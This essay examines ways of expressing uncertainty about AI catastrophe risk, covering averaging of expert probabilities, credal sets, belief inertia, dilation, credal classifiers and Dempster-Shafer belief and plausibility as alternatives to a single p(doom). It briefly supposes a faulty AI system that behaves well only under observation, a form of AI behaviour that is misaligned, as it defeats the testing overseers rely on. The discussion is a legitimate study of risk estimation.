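Critics objected that anyone who accepted the simulations should not act on a probability of 1.6%. The averaging formula requires the arithmetic mean, which is about 9.7%. The published results rule out 1.6%, because if 5% of the possible worlds carry a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

The choice of average can reverse a decision. For the two experts on the software system, the geometric mean of the odds gives a 6.7% chance of a fault, which is low enough that the company should release the system. But if one expert is right and the company has no idea which, releasing has an expected utility of 7.8 under one expert's probability and −12 under the other's, or −2.1 on average. The company should then withhold the system, as the arithmetic mean of 11% implies.

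*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on an online forum, adds an argument from consistency. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric method assigns 32.5% to every event, for a total of 97.5%. The arithmetic mean gives each event one third.

Forecasters who replied to the essay presented contrary evidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, averaging the logarithms of the odds has predicted yes-or-no questions better than averaging the probabilities. One of the forecasters also simulated experts who watch the same stream of evidence but stop at different times. The experts who watch longest tend to make more extreme forecasts, and averaging the logarithms of the odds does better because it gives extreme forecasts more influence.

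These replies support using the geometric mean to pool opinions into a single forecast, but not to average over the possibilities in one's own probability distribution. Bates wrote that we more likely than not live in a world with a risk below 3%, treating the simulations as possible worlds with probabilities attached. Under that interpretation, the arithmetic mean is the right average. If the simulations are only opinions to pool, the geometric mean is defensible, but the claim about which world we probably live in no longer follows.

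Even the 9.7% figure assumes that the steps are unrelated, because it picks each answer from a random respondent. The survey does not support that assumption, and a person who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the rest. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers together gives an arithmetic mean of about 17%. Bates himself called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Correlation can also make a large difference in the four-layer example. If it is equally likely that all four layers have a 90% chance of failing or that all four have a 10% chance, the mean risk rises from 6.25% to about 33%. If the first layer then fails, the others are probably weak too, so the probability that the second will fail rises from 50% to 82%.

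The respondents also gave direct estimates of the overall risk, which averaged 23.2%, so uncertainty about the steps does not by itself make the risk small. Much of the fall to 1.6% came from the choice of average and from mixing different people's answers.

### What the hierarchical model can do

The hierarchical model passes the test of guiding choice, because it always yields a single probability and therefore a decision. That decision may depend on second-level weights for which nobody has much evidence, as the company's decision did.

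A single Bayesian model can also learn, so long as one of the listed possibilities is true and the tests resemble real use. Enough tests will bring the engineer's and the newcomer's estimates close to the true failure rate, and so to agreement, unless a prior rules that rate out. We have no such series of trials for an AI catastrophe. A person can split a 10% risk into an even chance of 1% and 19%, or an even chance of 9.9% and 10.1%, and no one could tell from the catastrophe itself which split was better. The split is useful only if it corresponds to something people can investigate, such as whether an alignment method works.

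A single Bayesian model can show that the engineer's 1% is backed by less evidence than the older system's, but not where her distribution came from. Beta(1, 99) could summarise a real record of one failure in 100 tests, or it could be a curve she chose because it roughly fitted her hunch. If she chose it to fit a hunch, she could just as well have defended Beta(2, 198), which has the same mean and twice the weight. She could add a third level to express her doubt about the second, but the levels would again average into a single distribution, and she would also have to justify the new weights. The alternative is to use a credal set, which keeps every distribution she could defend without averaging them.

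## Sets of probabilities as a representation of ignorance

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one person's beliefs. The auditors' two experts have priors of 2% and 20% for a hidden fault, and these priors form a small credal set with no weight attached to either.

The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, describe them as a pessimistic and an optimistic assessment of how likely the event is. One formula connects them:

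upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A

The auditors' upper probability for a fault is 20%, so their lower probability for a sound system is 80%. In Precise Bayesianism the set has only one member, so the lower and upper probabilities are equal.

To learn from evidence, a person conditionalizes every function in the set on it, discarding any that gave the evidence a probability of zero. A silent test, as before, changes the auditors' 2% and 20% to 0.4% and 5%. An alarm would have changed them to 25% and 80%, a much wider interval. Because the experts agree about the likelihoods, either result leaves the odds of a fault 12.25 times as high under one expert's function as under the other's. Further tests will bring the two probabilities together only by pushing both towards zero or one.

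Recording only a pair of bounds for each probability loses information about the set. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but they add up to exactly 2/3 under every function in the set. The two intervals alone don't include that constraint.

### Intervals in the four-layer model

Credal sets can distinguish the two people who both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 6.25%. Suppose the one who guessed allows each layer's conditional chance of failure to be anything from 30% to 70%. The probability of catastrophe then lies between 0.3⁴ and 0.7⁴, or 0.8% and 24%. The one who studied the layers for years might allow only 45% to 55%, which gives 4.1% to 9.2%. The ranges show the difference directly, whereas resilience appears only in how each person would respond to new evidence.

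The philosopher Franz Huber has proposed a measure of how far the evidence leaves a hypothesis undecided. It is 1 minus the lower probability of the hypothesis minus the lower probability of its negation. This is 1 − 0.008 − 0.760, or about 0.23, for the person who guessed, and always zero for a precise Bayesian.

The interval can be wide because evidence is scarce or because the evidence conflicts. The statistician Peter Walley tentatively suggested using its width to measure how little evidence there is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. If one reliable witness reports that a coin favours heads and another that it favours tails, the interval may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. Similarly, a wide interval for AI risk can mean that experts have studied the risk carefully and disagree.

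Imprecision can also result from precise judgements. Suppose a person is confident that each of two layers, taken alone, has a 50% chance of failing, but has no idea how the failures are related. If p and q are the two chances, the chance that both layers fail lies between the larger of 0 and p + q − 1 and the smaller of p and q. Here the range is 0 to 50%, and it is the same for the chance that four such layers all fail. She can get a figure of 6.25% for four layers only by adding an assumption about how the failures are related, such as independence.

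### The case for imprecise beliefs

The philosopher James Joyce compares a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias. A precise Bayesian will usually give heads a probability of one half in both cases. Joyce would represent belief about the fair coin by one half alone, and belief about the other coin by the set of all values from 0 to 1. Scott Sturgeon holds more generally that precise evidence justifies a precise attitude, while imprecise evidence justifies at best an imprecise one.

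Gregory Wheeler has criticised this matching of evidence and attitude, but the argument for credal sets depends only on the weaker claim that evidence sometimes permits an imprecise attitude. Miriam Schoenfield rejects that claim too, arguing that evidence always supports a precise probability, which people may fail to reach because their ability to calculate is limited. On her view, a perfect reasoner with our evidence about AI would have an exact p(doom), whereas Joyce holds that better reasoning could not supply what the evidence lacks.

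The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Jacob Chandler that spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, as a precise Bayesian might, is not a way of having no opinion. To illustrate with a simple example, suppose we know only that some AI capability doubles every 2 to 10 months. If we spread our probability evenly over the doubling time, there is a 50% chance that it exceeds six months. If we instead state the same information as a speed of 0.1 to 0.5 doublings a month and spread our probability evenly over the speed, that chance falls to 17%. The set of all distributions over the range gives a chance of 0% to 100% under either description.

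Another argument is against Savage's completeness axiom, which requires a person either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Mark Kaplan rejects completeness even as an ideal. He argues that a person with complete preferences has a definite probability for every hypothesis, and so is not "giving evidence its due" when her evidence is thin. Levi, who introduced the term "credal set", held that a rational person may still have several permissible rankings of her options when she has to choose.

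Dropping completeness leads to credal sets. If a person has gaps in her preferences, each way of filling them that satisfies the remaining axioms gives a complete ranking, which yields one probability function. Together these functions form a credal set.

Behaviourists object that a person must eventually choose, and that the choice reveals a preference. Joyce replies that we must know something about a person's state of mind to tell whether a choice reveals what they want. If the company tosses a coin to decide whether to release the system, and then releases it, this does not show that the company considers a fault less than 9.1% likely.

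Defenders of imprecision also argue that a best guess can be arbitrary. If the person whose interval is 0.8% to 24% had to give a single number, she could combine the midpoints of the layers' ranges and report 6.25%, or take the midpoint of the final interval and report 12.4%. If nothing in her evidence favours one method over the other, the number she gives need not be what she believes.

The ends of the interval are arbitrary too. If she had allowed each layer a range of 25% to 75%, her upper probability would have been 32% instead of 24%. Defenders of intervals accept this, but answer that having to make some arbitrary choices is no reason to make more. That is a reasonable defence of intervals as a record of the evidence, but it is less reassuring to someone who plans to act on the upper probability.

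### Whether the extra complexity is worth it

Some Bayesians see no compelling reason to use sets of probabilities. A set of probability functions is harder to state and compute with than a single function, and a person with precise probabilities can still gather more evidence or look for options that do well under several assumptions. Experienced forecasters' precise probabilities for political events also do better than chance, so best guesses can contain information. This is a good reason to use narrow intervals where forecasters have a track record, but nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

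Jon Williamson adds that if the evidence is too thin to determine a single probability, it is probably also too thin to determine the boundaries of a set of probabilities. The argument for sets then seems to call for sets of sets, and so on. To avoid this "uncertainty escalator", he would use a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the right level of detail depends on the task, just as someone predicting the tides has to include the moon but can ignore Venus.

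By that standard, the auditors need both experts' figures only before the test, when the two figures lead to different decisions. So the set is most informative when it doesn't determine what to do. Adam Elga has objected that a person with a credal set may even turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit.

### Belief inertia

The widest possible interval may seem the natural way to represent complete ignorance, but a person who starts with it cannot learn by updating each function. Suppose the auditors allow the prior for a fault, x, to take any value from 0 to 1. After a silent test, each function gives

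P(fault | silence) = 0.2x / (0.2x + 0.95(1 − x))

The posterior is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1. It changes continuously with x, so it takes every value in between, and the interval after the test is still 0 to 1. For example, a prior of 83% becomes 50%, and a prior of 98% becomes about 90%.

Ten silent tests would not narrow the range of probabilities either. They would reduce a prior of 5.8 million to one in favour of a fault to about 50%, but the set also contains functions with higher prior odds. This is true even if the set excludes priors of exactly 0 and 1. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and Levi discussed it as early as 1980.

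Susanna Rinard concludes that complete ignorance of this kind is never a legitimate state of belief. Walley was less troubled by it, regarding it as a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions. He pointed out that priors nearly as uninformative can still lead to reasonable conclusions.

His remedy for repeated trials uses the Beta distributions with which the engineer and the newcomer described a system's failure rate. It fixes the sum a + b at some number s and allows the mean to be anything between 0 and 1. Before any test, the probability that the system fails its next job can therefore be almost anything. But no distribution in the set has more weight than s tests. If s is 2, a distribution with a mean of 99.9% falls to 67% after a single clean test. After n tests with k failures, the bounds are

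lower = k / (n + s)  and  upper = (k + s) / (n + s)

If s = 2 and 1,000 tests produce no failures, the interval for the probability of failure is 0 to 2/1,002, or about 0.2%. If the next test is a failure, the interval becomes 0.1% to 0.3%.

This also removes an oddity of the newcomer's prior, which gave a lower estimate after clean tests because she claimed to know less. Adding probability functions to a credal set can never reduce the upper probability. The newcomer's distribution belongs to the set with s = 1, and after 1,000 clean tests that set has an upper probability of 0.1%, a hundred times her estimate.

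But the tests provide no basis for choosing s. After a clean run, the upper probability is the estimate of someone who had already seen s failures before testing began, and those failures are imaginary. One reason to choose s = 2 is that its intervals always contain the estimates from two common default priors, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(½, ½), but this reason comes from statistical convention and has nothing to do with AI. If the company requires an upper probability below 0.5%, it needs about 400 clean tests with s = 2 and about 2,000 with s = 10. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, n remains zero and the interval remains 0 to 1 whatever the value of s.

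A different remedy is to discard hypotheses that fit the data badly. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) divide each hypothesis's likelihood by that of the best-fitting hypothesis and keep only those above a cutoff. For a failure rate θ and 1,000 clean tests, the ratio is (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰, so a 5% cutoff keeps rates from 0 to 0.3%. Someone still has to choose the cutoff, but it is easier to interpret than s, because a 5% cutoff excludes exactly the failure rates that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance.

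Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, also gives up Bayes' theorem. He starts with "between 0 and 1" as the prior for every open question and constructs ranges with guaranteed error rates over repeated use. He does this because a theorem by Balch and colleagues (2019) implies that any method that turns data into a single distribution over a continuous quantity will often give a high probability to some false hypothesis. For example, if the true failure rate is 1% and the posterior is spread between 0.5% and 2%, the posterior will give a very high probability to the false hypothesis that the rate is outside 0.999% to 1.001%. Martin argues that less contrived hypotheses have the same problem. A Bayesian can reply that her probabilities are right on average if her prior is right, but Martin is concerned with people who have no real information from which to form a prior.

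As applied here, neither Walley's model nor the likelihood cutoff protects the company from the earlier example's faulty system, which behaves well under observation. That system would get the same upper probability of 0.2% or 0.3%.

### Dilation

Evidence can also make a precise probability imprecise. In a 2010 example by Roger White, a person knows nothing about whether a proposition X is true. Someone who does know paints over a fair coin so that she cannot see which side is heads. He writes the true statement, either "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and then tosses the coin. It lands with "X" facing up.

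Before the toss, her probability for heads was one half. Now the coin shows heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so her probability for heads must equal her probability for X, which is anything from 0 to 1. If "not X" had landed facing up, her probability for heads would have equaled her probability for not-X, which has the same range. She therefore knew before the toss that her precise probability would spread over the whole interval whichever side she saw, an effect called dilation.

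White thinks dilation is a sign that something is wrong with imprecise beliefs. Dilation seems to violate the principle that a person's probabilities today should match what she expects them to be tomorrow. However, every function in her set satisfies it. A function that gives X a probability of 80% gives heads 80% after one result and 20% after the other, which average to 50%. The two results lead to different sets of functions, even though the intervals for heads are identical. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum add that learning that two propositions have the same truth value has unintuitive effects even on precise probabilities.

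A safety test can have the same effect if nobody knows what its results mean. Suppose the company's records show that 10% of its systems have the hidden fault. A new tool looks for a certain pattern inside a system and finds it in half of all systems. The auditors do not know whether the fault makes the pattern more or less common, so they allow the share of faulty systems that show it, a, to be anything from 10% to 90%. Then

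P(fault | pattern) = 0.1a / 0.5 = 0.2a

P(fault | no pattern) = 0.1(1 − a) / 0.5 = 0.2(1 − a)

Each of these ranges from 2% to 18%. Before using the tool, the company had a clear reason to withhold the system, because 10% is above the 9.1% threshold. Afterwards, whatever the tool finds, some functions favour release and others do not. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that, for a precise Bayesian, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Dilation undermines that result for credal sets, although Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that part of it still holds.

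A precise Bayesian who sets a at 50% will stay at 10% and ignore the tool. Her decision is easier, but her single probability doesn't show that the pattern might be an important clue. The wider interval does, and the company can investigate by running the tool on old systems that it knows to be faulty. If 80% of them show the pattern, the probability of a fault is 16% with the pattern and 4% without it, and the decision is clear either way. A Bayesian who put probabilities on the values of a could also see why this test is useful, so the advantage of the credal set here is that its interval records the uncertainty about a.

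### Scoring imprecise forecasts

A forecaster can use a scoring rule to check precise probabilities against events. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The rule is strictly proper, meaning that a person whose probability is 30% expects a better score from reporting 30% than from any other number. In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no scoring rule with ordinary numerical scores can be strictly proper for imprecise probabilities.

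The difficulty arises even with a single event. A scoring rule must give an interval one penalty if the event happens and another if it does not. If precise probabilities receive their Brier scores, there are two possibilities. Some precise probability may do at least as well as the interval whatever happens, in which case accuracy gives a person no reason to report the interval. Otherwise, the interval does better than some precise probability whatever happens, and someone with that probability would do better by reporting an interval she does not believe. For example, averaging the penalties at the two ends of the interval from 30% to 70% gives 0.29 in either outcome, while a precise 50% gets 0.25. Counting only the better end would give the interval from 0% to 100% a perfect score every time.

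The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a serious failing and lists several responses. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler propose a weaker property that a score for imprecise probabilities can have. Jennifer Carr and Jason Konek suggest other ways to score them. Ben Levinstein argues that the problem affects people whose beliefs are definitely imprecise, but not those for whom it is indeterminate which precise belief they have.

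The lack of a proper score for intervals matters more for learning. A forecaster who always answers "0 to 1" is never wrong, and without such a score it is hard to say how much narrower her intervals should be. This does not make a precise p(doom) more accurate, since one catastrophe would not give us enough outcomes to score anyone.

### Image classifiers and unfamiliar inputs

Machine-learning researchers can test some of these ideas on thousands of cases. An image classifier gives a probability to each class of object it has learned, and ideally it is less certain about images unlike those in its training data. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its internal settings and averages the resulting predictions. A credal classifier produces a set of distributions for each image, for instance by keeping the predictions of several networks separate. A random-set network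 gives values to groups of classes, such as "cat or dog", as in Dempster-Shafer theory, and these values define a credal set.

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) describes a common uncertainty score for a credal set, which is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over the classes. Researchers check whether unfamiliar images get higher scores than familiar ones. They usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

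Supporters of these methods report clear successes. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) reports that its random-set classifier detected unfamiliar images better than leading Bayesian and ensemble methods. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) draws on this and similar results to argue that no single distribution can fully express ignorance. It also acknowledges that the field has no accepted overall measure for comparing such predictions.

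A broader comparison, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), had more mixed results. It tested 23 methods, but no random-set networks, on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes). The table shows the AUROC of some of these methods on images very different from the training data, averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
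| Single ordinary network | 0.912 | 0.779 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.835 | 0.778 |
| Deep ensemble (average of several networks) | 0.928 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper (a set built from an ensemble) | 0.952 | 0.828 |
| Credal Bayesian network | 0.898 | 0.823 |
| Efficient credal prediction | 0.600 | 0.678 |

The credal wrapper beats the Bayesian network by 0.117 on CIFAR-10 and 0.050 on ImageNet. The deep ensemble, which averages its predictions into one distribution, achieves about four-fifths of that improvement. Using a set adds a small further gain of 0.024 on CIFAR-10 and 0.008 on ImageNet. The worst credal method does much worse than the Bayesian network on both datasets. Results also vary between kinds of data. In *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a simple credal ensemble used as a baseline for data about linked items had AUROCs from 0.30, well below guessing, to 0.94.

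A method that ranks images well may still produce credal sets that miss the true distribution. Hofman and colleagues tested the sets on three collections in which several annotators had labelled each image, and treated the distribution of those labels as the true one. The sets contained it for 2% to 83% of the images, depending on the method and the collection. The method that reached 83% produced much wider sets than its competitors.

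Löhr and colleagues make the set wider when less training data resembles a new image. Their method measures how much similar data there is and applies the likelihood cutoff to that data alone. Halving the amount of similar data doubles the permitted distance from the best-fitting distribution.

Even then, the set covers only the classes the system already has. If a classifier has learned to recognise ten kinds of animal and receives a picture of a lorry, users may see from a wide set that something is unusual. But every distribution in that set divides all its probability among the ten animals, leaving none for a lorry.

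## Belief and plausibility as a replacement for p(doom)

A policymaker who asks an expert for p(doom) gets one number that mixes the evidence for a catastrophe with the evidence against it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a May 2026 brief by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities. It also advises them to ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The two answers don't have to add up to 100%, and whatever is left over counts as ignorance.

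The mathematics comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. People now use it in fields from medicine to climate science, according to Pichon's *Introduction to belief functions* (2025).

### Mass, belief and plausibility

Lohn explains the theory with a six-sided die. A person has seen only three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. A Bayesian divides her probability among single outcomes, but in Dempster-Shafer theory a person can also assign some of it to a set of outcomes without dividing it further. The amount she gives to a set is its mass, and the masses add up to 1. For the die, "star" has a mass of 1/6, "no star" has 2/6, and the set containing both has 3/6, for the three sides she hasn't seen. Two definitions follow:

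belief in A = total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside A

plausibility of A = total mass of the sets that overlap A = 1 − belief in not-A

Her belief in a star is therefore 1/6, and its plausibility is 4/6, because only the two blank sides count against it. Her belief in "no star" is 2/6, so her two beliefs add up to only 1/2. If she had to give a probability, Lohn suggests 1/3, the share of stars among the sides she has seen.

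Here belief and plausibility are also the lower and upper probabilities of a credal set, since the die has between one and four stars. But some credal sets have no equivalent in the theory. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives the example of three possible events, exactly one of which will happen, where we know only that none has a probability above 1/2. Each event would need a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/2. Each pair would then need a mass of 1/2, so the masses of the three pairs would add up to 1.5, but all masses together must add up to 1.

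The theory is most natural for testimony. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. He is guilty if she is reliable, but if she is not, her accusation is not evidence either way, so the other 20% does not support his innocence. Belief in his guilt is 80%, belief in his innocence is zero, and the plausibility of his guilt is 100%. Pearl interprets belief in this sense as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which may be much lower than the probability that the claim is true.

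### How estimates of 0.1% and 25% can share a belief

Lohn writes an expert's view of AI risk as three numbers: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). He applies them to two groups in a forecasting study, whose estimates of the risk were 0.1% and 25%. To turn three numbers into a probability he uses C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out. The groups could then have exactly the same belief in catastrophe:

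| Group | C | N | I | Plausibility of catastrophe | C / (C + N) | Ignorance shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% | 50% |

On these numbers, the groups agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility. The groups' stated reasons suggest to him that the concerned group does have more belief in catastrophe, and the sceptics more belief in safety.

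The last column shows how much the gap between the groups depends on the conversion. The formula C / (C + N), which *The intersection probability* (2022) calls the relative belief of singletons, is one of several in the literature. The logician Philippe Smets instead divided the mass on each set equally among its members, as *A new probabilistic transformation of belief mass assignment* (2008) explains. His reason, according to *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015), was that someone who doesn't know how an event will occur has no grounds for favouring one way over another. Smets's method shrinks the 250-fold gap between the groups to a factor of two.

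Another of Lohn's examples is an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. His formula gives 25%, while equal sharing gives about 50%. The 25% depends only on the 0.4% of the mass that isn't ignorance. If N were 0.001, it would double to 50%, although the expert would have barely changed her mind. Extrapolating from three sides of a die to the other three is reasonable if chance decided which sides we saw, but extrapolating from 0.4% of the mass to the other 99.6% is much harder to justify.

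Lohn says in a footnote that a Bayesian in effect treats ignorance as a uniform prior of 50%, but this doesn't fit his formula. Combining this expert's numbers with a 50–50 prior by Dempster's rule (explained in the next example) again gives about 50%.

Equal sharing has the same weakness as the even spread over an AI capability's doubling time, because the result depends on how someone describes the possibilities. If the same expert splits "catastrophe" into catastrophes from misuse and from loss of control, her probability of catastrophe rises from about 50% to about 67%, although her belief and plausibility do not change.

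Two groups with estimates of 0.1% and 25% can still share a belief of 0.0005 under equal sharing, but the sceptics must then assign 0.0005 to doom, 0.9985 to safety and 0.001 to ignorance. They would be almost certain of safety, rather than half ignorant. An analyst who has only a probability therefore cannot work out what the expert thinks of the evidence and has to ask. This supports Lohn's advice about the extra questions more than it supports his conversion.

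### Combining two experts

Dempster's rule combines two bodies of evidence. It multiplies each mass from one expert by each mass from the other and gives the product to whatever outcomes the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts as conflict, K. The rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − K so that the masses add up to 1 again:

m(A) = (sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose overlap is A) / (1 − K)

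Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% confident in catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. The result depends on what each means by the remaining 85% or 80%.

If the remaining masses of 0.85 and 0.8 represent ignorance, the two sources don't conflict. Multiplying their masses on catastrophe gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. Multiplying each source's mass on catastrophe by the other's mass on ignorance adds 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. The combined belief in catastrophe is therefore 0.32, and its plausibility is 1.

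If they mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the same 0.29 becomes conflict. The experts agree on catastrophe with a mass of 0.03 and on safety with a mass of 0.68. Dempster's rule divides both masses by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.042. An alternative rule from the computer scientist Ronald Yager keeps both masses unchanged and assigns the 0.29 to ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

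In Lohn's third case, an analyst treats each expert as 30% reliable, so they multiply C and N by 0.3 and assign the remaining 0.7 to ignorance.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of safety | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of safety, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
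| Certainty of safety, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Dempster's rule combines two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%. Lohn points out that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, but this is true only for a prior of 50%, which makes each estimate evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started from a prior of 1% and raised it to 15% and 20% on separate evidence, each estimate would be evidence for catastrophe, and a Bayesian would combine them to about 81%. The three numbers don't record the prior an expert started from, so an analyst who applies Dempster's rule to them cannot tell these cases apart.

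### Conflict and shared evidence

In 1984 Lotfi Zadeh published a counterexample to Dempster's rule, which Sentz and Ferson retell in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002). One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives the same patient a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and its combined mass is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and rescales what is left, so belief in the tumour becomes 100%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief in the tumour is 0.01%.

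Researchers still disagree about how damaging this is. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calls it a critical failure of the theory and recommends possibility theory instead. Defenders usually respond that an analyst should check the conflict first and discount unreliable sources. If she treats each doctor as 90% reliable, belief in the tumour falls to about 1%. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that she has no theory for determining beforehand when to trust the rule.

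A Bayesian who multiplied the doctors' probabilities would also get a 100% probability of a tumour, because each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If each had given it 1%, the probability of a tumour would be about 0.5%. Zadeh's example is therefore a better argument against carelessly assigning probabilities of zero than against Dempster's rule in particular.

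With only two outcomes, discarding the conflict causes a different problem. Suppose one expert is 99% certain of an AI catastrophe and another is 99% certain of safety. Dempster's rule assigns a belief of 50% to each outcome and nothing to ignorance, the same result as for two experts who both thought the chances were even. Yager's rule assigns about 1% to each outcome and 98% to ignorance, which represents the disagreement far better.

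Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Sentz and Ferson stress that Dempster's rule is not idempotent, meaning that combining a body of evidence with itself changes the result. Suppose ten experts have all read the same article and are each 15% confident in catastrophe. If they assign the other 85% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief in catastrophe of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. If they assign it to safety, the rule gives about three in 100 million. The article justifies neither figure, and people who study AI risk do read many of the same articles.

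Lohn recognises the problem and recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who share their evidence. This method extends the geometric mean of the odds to all three numbers. For his two experts at 30% reliability, it gives a belief of 0.052, between their individual beliefs of 0.045 and 0.06. But real experts share only some of their evidence, so the analyst still has to judge how far to treat them as independent.

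He also calls the number of rules, and the strange results some of them give, an important shortcoming. Experts asked for belief and plausibility are still trying to "quantify the unknowable", and they have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. But it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether her claim is true. His main aim is to communicate risk more clearly, and he doesn't promise more accurate forecasts.

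### Pearl's objections

Lohn quotes Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, as agreeing that belief and plausibility offer a rich language for describing evidence. But in the next sentence of his abstract, Pearl says that the methods for turning this evidence into a basis for decisions cannot use that richness, and that simpler likelihood-based methods challenge them.

His main complaint is that decision makers usually need to know how likely something is, not how likely the evidence is to prove it. An engineer deciding whether to replace a component wants the probability that it is faulty. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter tosses a fair coin to guess which, saying ham on heads and turkey on tails. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Neither heads nor tails proves that Paul will win, so Paul's belief in winning is zero. If Paul learned that the sandwich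 was ham, heads would prove that he had won, so his belief would rise to one half. Learning that it was turkey would have the same effect. Someone who acted on belief might therefore pay to find out what was in the sandwich, although knowing wouldn't change the chance of winning. Under every probability function in a credal set, as for a precise Bayesian, that chance is one half throughout.

Dempster's rule does help with learning, because it can avoid belief inertia. A person who starts with all her mass on ignorance, and then hears from the expert who is 15% confident and otherwise ignorant, moves from a belief of 0 to 0.15. Pearl worries that the rule can also remove uncertainty that the evidence leaves in place. In a well-known puzzle, one of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and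 the jailer names the second. Nobody knows how the jailer chooses if the first prisoner is guilty, so the probability that the first prisoner is guilty could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both belief and plausibility.

Pearl thinks belief is useful for reporting how strongly evidence supports a claim. If the evidence supports a claim to degree p and is otherwise uninformative, a Bayesian can treat that evidence as 1 / (1 − p) times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The combined belief of 0.32 from Lohn's experts then becomes a factor of about 1.47, which would raise a prior of 1% to about 1.5% and a prior of 10% to about 14%. A policymaker who heard "a 32% belief in catastrophe" could easily think the evidence was much more alarming than that.

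### What the two outcomes leave out

Plausibility can also alarm people for the wrong reason, because a claim nobody has investigated has a plausibility near 1. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures for AI may lead to more aggressive policy. Such figures would show how little evidence there is against a catastrophe, but not whether anyone has looked for ways one could happen.

"Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" together cover every possible outcome. If the drifting copies in the earlier example caused a disaster, it would count as a catastrophe even though none of the auditors had thought of it. But suppose two experts both report C = 0.05, N = 0.8 and I = 0.15. One has examined fifty failure modes and the other three, and each bases her 0.8 on having ruled out most of her own list. The second expert should probably move much of her 0.8 to ignorance. The three numbers don't show this,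 because her 0.15 covers only her uncertainty about questions she has already considered.

Adding the failure modes to the list of outcomes would show which ones each expert had considered, but it would not make the list complete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully enumerate the relevant events for frontier AI. In *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2013) accepts that a person can list only the possibilities she can conceive of and can express no belief about the others. Mass on the whole list means that she doesn't know which listed possibility is true.

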